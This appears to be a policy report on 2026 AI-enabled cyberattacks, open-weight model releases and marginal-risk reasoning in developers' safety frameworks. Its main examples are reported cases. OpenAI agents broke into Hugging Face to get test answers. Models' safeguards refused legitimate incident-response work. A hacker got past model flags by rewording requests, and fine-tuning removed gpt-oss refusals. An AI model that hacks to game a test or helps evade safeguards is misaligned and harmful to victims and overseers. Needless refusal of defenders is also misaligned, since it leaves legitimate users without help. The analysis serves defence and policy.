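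Leaving out open-weight models made little difference to GLM-5.3, since a voluntary American framework could not have bound Z.ai. It mattered more for American developers of open-weight models, who were left without an agreed way to show the government a dangerous model before anyone could download it. The secrecy caused a more immediate problem. On 4 August, 24 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, it was still unclear which trusted partners would get early access, so a rural hospital could not tell whether it would be one of them.

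### Defenders without access

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to the ExploitGym test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how they uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected login credentials and reached the production database within hours, work that would have taken a skilled person weeks.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion. The security team then asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company's complaint that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also avoided sharing stolen credentials with other companies.

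Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used the older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploits.

Since at least May, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had allowed approved security professionals to use its models without some of the safeguards. But a company can't wait for approval in the middle of a breach, so it has to apply beforehand. Anthropic expanded the programme to include its most capable models on 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

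David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, concluded more broadly from the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His argument is persuasive for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 could evidently do. In July it was a poor argument for letting closed models build exploits, because they were still far ahead of open-weight models at that task, and removing their safeguards would have given attackers a capability they could not get by downloading an open-weight model.

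Small firms, hospitals and volunteer maintainers received very different kinds of help:

- **Small firms** mostly depended on their suppliers' updates. They could also search their own code with public models, but only if they had someone to act on the results.
- **Hospitals** had the Five Eyes advice, and Anthropic's June expansion included some healthcare organisations. The executive order promised rural hospitals help with tools, but its plan for sharing frontier models was unfinished in August.
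- **Volunteer maintainers** received thousands of bug reports. Anthropic's $4 million in donations was intended to help them cope, and it also worked with the open-source programme Alpha-Omega on sorting reports. Its offer of usage credits was 25 times as large, although partners could use those credits to write patches as well as to find flaws.

### Competing accounts of the head start

Fasano and colleagues' claim that Project Glasswing provided a head start is credible for companies such as Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products and fixed them months before GLM-5.3 appeared. It is much weaker for open-source software, where most of the reported flaws were still unfixed on 28 August. An attacker with GLM-5.3 could search the same public code, and finding flaws is the skill in which open-weight models have been closest to the frontier.

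*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 26 June 2026) argued that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions, claimed to have permission and left his own CV on a server he used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past the flags by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the same hacker could now carry out such attacks with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine.

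This is good evidence that ordinary break-ins do not require a frontier model, and that companies with poor basic security were exposed regardless of what happened to Mythos. It does not show that access to Mythos-class models had stopped mattering, because GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Defenders had nine more weeks before an open-weight model could build them at that level. Uren discounted access too early but was right to put securing systems first, since that helps against attackers with or without a Mythos-class model.

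Axios blamed part of the delay on infighting in Washington and on confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk. The dispute over Fable 5 fits that description. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was and had no common scale for judging it. They kept two models from nearly all users for an eighth of the 143 days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for "cutting each other off left and right".

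Maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down in May, before the executive order or the suspension, so the disputes in Washington do not explain the backlog of unfixed flaws. If the government had acted faster, it could have done most for the organisations that no developer had selected, by deciding who would get access and paying people to check and repair open-source code.

The last column of the table describes the position on 28 August.

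| Date in 2026 | Action | Who benefited | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic starts Project Glasswing | About 50 partners and users who installed their fixes | Fixes for over 80% of the open-source flaws reported |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Infrastructure operators and software suppliers in over 15 countries | Access for most of the hundreds of thousands expected to need it |
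| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Federal agencies; small hospitals, banks and utilities if help reached them | A public list of who would get early access |
| 12 June to 1 July | US government suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then relents | Few defenders; Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier | An agreed scale for judging bypasses |
| 22 June | Five Eyes agencies issue their warning | Any organisation able to follow the advice | Money and staff for replacing old systems |
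| Late June | OpenAI loosens GPT-5.5-Cyber and announces Patch the Planet | Registered defenders and open-source projects | Help for defenders who had not registered |
| July | Hugging Face investigates its breach with GLM-5.2 | Hugging Face | Closed models that reliably help during an attack |
| 4 August | White House reviews its draft framework with companies | Developers invited to the meetings | Coverage of open-weight models and a published text |

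## Judging whether the preparation worked

Preparation has worked if an open-weight model does less harm than it would have without the warning. Nobody can observe the harm that would have happened, so evaluators need indirect measures. They should choose these measures before the weights are released, because afterwards people can describe almost any result as a success.

| Measure | Result that would suggest success | What outsiders can see |
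|---|---|---|
| Share of known flaws fixed | Developers fix most serious flaws before the weights come out | A good deal for open-source software, little for companies' own code |
| Time from fix to installation | Most users update before attackers can build an exploit | Very little, though some software makers can count the users on each version |
| Attacks attributed to the model | Attackers try it and mostly fail | Only cases where investigators find the attackers' files or a provider's logs |
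| Losses against the earlier trend | Losses stay at or below the level the trend predicts | Incomplete totals, months late |

Open-source software did badly on the first measure. By 28 August, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in five of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. In October the developers of PHP, a programming language used on about 70% of the web, fixed a group of flaws called PHP2Shell that let attackers run commands on a server without logging in. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written news digest, reports that OpenAI's models had found the flaws in August, and that Mythos had analysed PHP's code before then. PHP's developers could therefore have fixed everything Mythos reported and still been exposed.

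The number of newly published flaws is a worse measure, because it rises when defenders do well. According to the same digest, the monthly total has grown from about 4,000 to 15,000 since April. The AI researcher Joshua Achiam reportedly counted about 16 major incidents in the worst week of "Black October", but only four had happened that week. The others were earlier discoveries that became public at the same time.

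Loss figures come closest to what matters, but one event can swamp them. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals in late October over a suspected theft of billions of dollars, and Lambert cautions that the industry's long history of thefts makes it a poor indicator of new harm. A comparison between groups would be more informative than a total. If $H$ is the average loss among organisations that received early help and $U$ the average among similar organisations that did not, the estimated effect of the help is

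$$(H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}).$$

If Project Glasswing's members had smaller losses than similar organisations that didn't get its help, that would suggest the help reduced losses. Similar organisations would be hard to find, because Anthropic picked the members for their importance and attackers may pick targets for the same reason. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

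### Fixes that have not reached users

Until users install a fix, it can make matters worse, because an attacker who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Suppose a user installs a fix $I$ days after it becomes public and an attacker needs $B$ days to turn it into an exploit. The user is exposed to that exploit for

$$\max(0,\ I - B) \text{ days}.$$

Someone who updates 14 days after a fix is published is safe from an attacker who needs 20 days to turn the fix into an exploit, but is exposed for 13 days if the attacker needs only one. Each fix permanently removes a flaw but also opens one of these windows of exposure. If models help developers publish many more fixes while users update no faster, attackers will have more windows to use.

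Epoch AI's study of 29 October 2026 tested this with Firefox. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix can appear there before Mozilla ships the update that contains it. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Updating promptly would not have helped, because Mozilla had not yet shipped the fixes.

Mozilla's work on Firefox with Mythos Preview is the best example of successful preparation by the first measure. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It also knows that some users update slowly, and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that it normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix. Epoch AI's result suggests that this secrecy now provides little extra time, since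 a model can work from the changed code without the report. Mozilla could do more by shipping each fix sooner after publishing it.

Keeping source code private doesn't stop a model from turning patches into exploits either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and got eight working exploits. It then gave the model 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and got eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control. The cost of an exploit varies widely with the target. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) reports that an exploit for one publicly listed flaw cost Anthropic $20.40.

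These researchers' experiments show that the share of flaws fixed is a misleading measure by itself, though they don't show that criminals have done the same. Installing an update isn't always enough, either. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes how the makers of the Alpine Linux operating system upgraded GitLab, the software that hosts their code, after a flaw with the highest possible severity score became public. The flaw was in Ruby, the language GitLab runs on, and they found out after someone attacked the server that the upgrade had left the old Ruby in place.

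### Attacks since the weights came out

On 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Blanco, summarising the argument a day later, wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

That was already becoming outdated. Also on 6 October, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said there were signs that AI agents had carried out some of a recent series of attacks on banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike published its analysis the next day, and that the models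 it named included GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3's part in the attacks is unclear. The attacker used Artex, a Chinese tool for testing network security. Artex can call on several AI models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, according to 정's *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (2026). CrowdStrike found that it ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for some sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which can run other companies' models. Headlines about "Claude agents" may therefore describe work done by other models.

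The bank attacks are the clearest public link between GLM-5.3 and serious harm, but nothing published shows that they would have failed without it. In September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but the attacker used it only as a supplement. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker used DeepSeek through a reseller's online service, which would not have required private hardware.

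Larger campaigns followed, and no public report appears to tie them to GLM-5.3:

- **ConnectWise.** On 21 October Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 for breaking into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, adds that the group sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, though most of its targeting failed.
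- **Vapor Panda.** CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. It aimed at more than 200 organisations, and Ghosts in the Machine's *200 Targets, 11 Days* (2026) puts the confirmed breaches at nine. These are CrowdStrike's own findings, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had confirmed them by early November.
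- **US agencies.** AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report of 4 December in which US officials said they suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex to enter sensitive CIA and FBI networks.

Such attacks also predate GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) covers a campaign, discovered in June, that used Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro against governments and financial firms. An evaluator who attributed every AI-run attack in the autumn to the new open weights would overlook this earlier trend.

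The ConnectWise campaign also depended heavily on access to accounts. Microsoft describes abuse of application credentials, and Le Fil IA reports about 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute against more than 2,250 organisations. Finding flaws with Mythos Preview would have done little to prevent that access. The strong authentication that the Five Eyes agencies recommended in June would probably have helped more.

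### Lambert's argument and its rivals

Lambert concluded from the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release that the model had done little damage. He argued that, since it had roughly the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming, the world would also have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. He contrasted this view with predictions such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

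The weak step in the argument is the inference from August back to April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had had 143 days to prepare, and Mozilla and other companies had used that time. A calm September is therefore little evidence of what would have happened without it. September was also a short test, and Blanco notes that Lambert himself expects the real answer to take years.

On 30 October, after Black October, Lambert conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. This position is more careful, and the strongest predictions of disaster have still not come true. But a small number of visible attacks could have at least four explanations, which call for different policies.

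| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation worked | Attacks using the model fail more often against organisations that had early help than against similar ones that did not | No published comparison; most reported open-source flaws had no known fix |
| The danger was overstated | Attackers use the model against unpatched systems and gain little | The bank attacker relied mainly on another model |
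| Attackers are slow | Use of the model keeps rising for months after release | The bank attacker was using it within about six weeks |
| Attacks go unattributed | Intrusions rise above the trend, and servers seized later contain the model | CrowdStrike could not identify Vapor Panda's second model |

If few attacks by capable groups follow a model's release, slow adoption is a poor explanation. Axios reported on 25 June, nine days after GLM-5.2's release, that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow as saying that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. Ordinary criminals may take longer to adopt them.

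Missing attribution must explain some of the quiet. CrowdStrike learned which models the bank attacker used because the attacker had left session histories in open directories, and Vapor Panda's controller also occasionally exposed its files. More careful attackers would not appear in such a record, especially if they ran the model on their own machines. Lambert points out that public evidence links most AI-assisted attacks to closed models. This could be because closed models caused most of the damage, or because only their developers kept logs.

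Preparation probably explains part of the calm at companies that fixed their own products, but it cannot explain much of it in open-source software, where most of the work was unfinished. The first three months were most likely less dangerous than the gravest warnings implied, though nobody can yet estimate by how much. Researchers could measure attackers' speed by connecting decoy computers running outdated software to the internet and recording how soon after each published fix the first working exploit reached them. If that time shortened after August while the decoys' defences stayed the same, attackers would be getting faster, whichever model they used.

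### Whether open models help defenders more

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during its breach in July. From that experience, its head, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, The Next Web reports. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The exchange took place before GLM-5.3 existed.

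Delangue has a point about access. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case, in which Fable 5's safeguards flagged a software team's request for a security scan. Whether his claim about scale holds depends on how a defence reaches people. An email provider can improve its filter once and protect every customer that day. A hospital that must test each update on old medical equipment gains much less from the same discovery.

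Artex, an AI agent, is an unplanned test of the disagreement. Its developer published it to help organisations find weaknesses in their own networks, and in September it won a Chinese competition for AI agents in cyber attack and defence. By the end of that month someone was using it against South Korean banks. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported on 9 October that the developer had withdrawn the public version. CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda's attacks begin eight days later. Le Fil IA mentions another group that used AI agents to reach at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina.

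This favours Papadatos on speed, though the news covers attacks and not networks quietly repaired with Artex. Delangue's argument holds for companies like his, whose staff could run a model on the company's own hardware within hours of a break-in. Most hospitals would benefit only if a supplier ran the defence for them.

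## Judging a release only against what is already available

Papadatos thinks developers should never publish the weights of a dangerous model. Many developers and officials use a weaker test and look only at a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. This works for a single decision, but over many releases the total risk can climb even if every release passes. Comparing a release with the wrong closed model can also let that one release remove all the warning time.

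### The case for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed the test because many warnings about open models lacked a comparison. A model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little, for example, if the same information is on the web. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
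2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a lot in fake sexual images of real people. For the first finding, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Neither assumption looks safe after GLM-5.3, so a finding of low marginal risk can become outdated within a few years.

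The idea soon reached US policy. In July 2024, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024). In the full report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already released. The last condition is there because restrictions work best on models nobody has published yet.

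NTIA added that it is not wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method was not a complete basis for release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

Suppose attackers always use the most capable model they can get that lacks working safeguards. Releasing one more model that is no better leaves their best option unchanged, so it causes no extra harm. Blocking the release would give up the benefits of open weights without preventing any harm.

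*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions under which this logic holds. The paper is about closed developers lowering their safeguards, but the conditions apply to open releases too. Attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks used several models.

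### How small increases add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, which is why critics compare the process to a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction. Suppose the rules allow a release to exceed the risk from the best available model by a share $g$. After $n$ releases that each use the whole allowance, the risk has grown from $R_0$ to

$$R_n = R_0(1+g)^n.$$

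If each release raises the risk by the allowed 10%, eight releases multiply it by $1.1^8 \approx 2.1$. Every developer could still truthfully report that its own model added only 10%. Strong open-weight models came out every 47 days between June and November 2026, and at that pace eight releases would take about a year.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This would slow the build-up of risk across releases but not stop it. If each release could add at most a tenth of the original risk, eight releases could still raise the risk to 1.8 times its original level.

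Even a ban on any measurable increase can fail if the tests are too imprecise to detect a 10% difference. Testers would find no significant change each time, while the real changes added up. They could catch this by comparing the eighth model with the best model available before the first release.

The formula assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders reduced the harm from a given capability by about 9% between releases, the total would stay level. The ratchet is therefore most dangerous when models improve faster than defenders can prepare, as happened in open-source software in 2026.

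### Matching a closed model

A single release can do more damage than a series of releases that each add a little risk, if its developer chooses the wrong comparison. A very capable closed model may give attackers little help because its developer limits access or blocks misuse. A developer who compares only capability scores can then release an equally capable open-weight model and report no added risk.

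If Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 on 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a comparison of the two would have shown almost no added ability to build exploits, but defenders would have had one day of warning instead of 143.

Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop a share $s$ of attempts at misuse. If attackers try equally often with an equally capable model that has no working safeguards, the number of successful attempts is multiplied by

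$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If a closed model's safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts, an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would let ten times as many through, and a test of capability alone would not detect the increase. If the closed model's safeguards stop nothing, there is no increase, and comparing the two models on capability alone is fair.

Kapoor and colleagues avoid this mistake by having the analyst assess the closed model's defences. Tse and colleagues are less consistent. They would scale pre-release checks to a model's capability relative to the closed frontier, with the most intensive checks for models that exceed it and standardised tests for models that equal it. The first open-weight model to equal a well-guarded closed one would therefore need only the standardised tests, even though it might be the first model that capable that attackers could use freely. Elsewhere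 in the same framework, they argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, which is the better rule.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025 is a well-documented example of marginal-risk reasoning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

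The researchers trained the model further with OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles with a hidden answer), gave it hacking tools, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

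The open-weight comparisons in biology were Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. The closed comparison was OpenAI's o3. For biology, this was a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by bypassing its safeguards.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
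| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (laboratory problems) | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
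| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Further training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it mostly failed them because it managed time badly, struggled with tools or stopped too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be feasible on a private copy of the software, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

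OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results supported the release. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach its "High" level in biology or cyberattack, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached that level even after OpenAI's own fine-tuning. OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and wrote that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

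The first question concerned an absolute level of danger, so gpt-oss could not have passed merely by being no more dangerous than other models. But the margin in biology was narrow. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI already treated as High, had also done about as well as o3 on most tasks.

The comparison with other open-weight models could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that experts had never put online, even before the extra training, so someone who trusted that test most would see a real advance.

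The comparison with o3 used a version that never refused, which the public could not use. Other comparisons with closed models have the same weakness. It mattered less in hacking, where the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues recognised that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single clear jump, so they recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

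### Frameworks that depend on competitors

Closed developers can use the same reasoning to weaken their own safeguards. If a rival has already released a similar model with weaker ones, keeping strong ones may do little to reduce the total risk. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found references to competitors' models, explicit or implied, in at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks. Four of them contain these clauses:

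| Developer and date of the version | Wording | What can depend on other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Safeguards for High or Critical models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | How strictly Google secures a model's weights, if it lacks such capabilities |
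| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Safeguards for models past a capability threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model counts as a critical risk |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the strictest conditions of the four. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". That last condition is easy to meet when the other model has open weights, because anyone can train its refusals away. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*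 (2026).

Anthropic's policy has changed several times. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic adopted a broader clause in October 2024. In the May 2025 version, it justified that clause by saying that its own contribution to the risk would be small, and promised to press the US government to act.

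Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that version in February. Both it and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, have an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic also now publishes regular risk reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that these are meant to be candid about models that pose a high absolute risk but add little marginal risk. Such reports would make a ratchet easier to notice.

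Google's quoted clause covers protection against theft, not refusals or monitoring. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company's framework also allows it to justify deploying a model based on marginal risk relative to competitors.

Meta's definition is the most permissive if read literally. Once two models can each enable an attack, neither is necessary for it, so neither would count as critical. A developer could therefore pass this test by releasing its model after another model that enables the same attack.

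Open releases and these clauses could reinforce each other. An open-weight model without working safeguards gives closed developers a reason to weaken theirs. If they do, the next open-weight developer can compare its model with a closed model that has weaker safeguards. David Sacks made the argument about closed developers after the Hugging Face breach.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Opus 4 needed stricter protections, and a rival's closed model is even harder to judge. An open-weight rival is easier to judge because anyone can test it. Even then, some harms grow with the number of users. If one popular model gives dangerous medical advice, a second popular model that gives the same advice will harm additional people.

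### Replies to the ratchet argument

The usual reply is that refusing to release a model changes little if someone else will release one anyway. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each should account for a substantial share of the total risk. A reply to the post uses the example of three developers who each act independently with 80% probability.

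The same example can be applied to releases. If each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. If one developer refuses, the chance falls only to 96%, but if all three refuse, it falls to zero. One developer can therefore be right that its own refusal would hardly matter, even though the three together could prevent the release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how this can lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

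The reply also doesn't account for delay. The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out 68 days after GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3 and nobody had hurried to replace it, defenders would have had at least 211 days after the Mythos Preview announcement instead of 143. Withholding the model would probably not have stopped the capability from spreading, but the extra time could have been valuable.

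Another objection is that a fixed baseline can block models whose release would do no harm. If regulators compared every release with the technology of 2022, they would have to block many models far weaker than ones people have already downloaded, which would protect nobody. The objection is strongest when some developers ignore the rule, because their releases make the fixed baseline obsolete. If every developer followed the rule, models as dangerous as the blocked ones would not already be available.

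Defenders of marginal analysis can also account for cumulative effects. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can compound across releases, and they want developers to review periodically whether the trend justifies a different threshold. This answers the ratchet argument in principle, but each developer assesses its own model, so someone else would have to add up the increases across developers.

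### Rules that could stop the ratchet

The table shows how the main remedies differ in a hypothetical example of eight releases, where the first model has a risk of 1 and each later model is 10% riskier than the one before.

| Rule | Releases that pass | Highest risk reached |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the latest model | All eight | 2.1 |
| At most 10% above a baseline fixed before the first release | The first | 1.1 |
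| Absolute limit of 1.5 | The first four | 1.46 |
| Shared budget of 0.5 in added risk | The first four | 1.46 |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses **a fixed baseline**. It first estimates the risk of an attack without language models, based on historical rates, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends only that developers state which kind of baseline they use, because their current policies are inconsistent about it.

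An absolute limit on risk stays the same when a competitor releases a dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that decisions on open weights cannot rest on comparisons with the developer's previous open release, calling that a "slippery slope". But an absolute limit is hard to apply, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so their probability is much harder to estimate than the difference between two models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that every company it assessed scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

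**A shared budget** would limit the total risk added by all developers. This matters when risks accumulate across models and do not depend only on the most dangerous one. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes such a budget for the components of one AI system, measuring risk as the expected harm over a set period. Extending it to a whole industry would require an authority to divide the budget, since the first large release could otherwise use all of it. Tse and colleagues' approach suggests that the budget could grow as society becomes better at absorbing attacks, allowing more capable releases.

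The most practical choice is to combine an absolute limit with a marginal test for models below it. The marginal test should compare a release only with models that attackers can already use without effective safeguards, so a developer could not use Mythos Preview to justify an equally capable open-weight model. Developers should also report the total change since a fixed date, which would reveal a series of small increases, though it would not block a release by itself.

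### Whether the ratchet has operated

Open-weight models have become more capable. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two steps, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3. Both steps were much larger than 10%, and competition between developers is enough to explain them. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so there is no public sign that a marginal-risk test influenced that release.

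The best evidence for the ratchet is gpt-oss. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might slightly increase biological capability, and compared it with existing models to support releasing it. But this is only one step, and OpenAI also applied an absolute threshold. Showing that the ratchet had operated would require evidence that later developers used gpt-oss, or its successors, to justify further increases.

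Safety frameworks have changed in the direction critics feared. The first versions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no competitor clause, and Anthropic's clause applied only in an emergency. All three companies had broader language by early 2025. However, in September 2025 Google removed a line that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

There appears to be no public case of a company lowering its safeguards under such a clause. OpenAI promised to announce any such change. On 1 September 2026, four days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, OpenAI announced that Astra needed stronger safeguards. That announcement is only weak evidence that the clause is harmless, because Astra was much more capable than the open-weight models available then.

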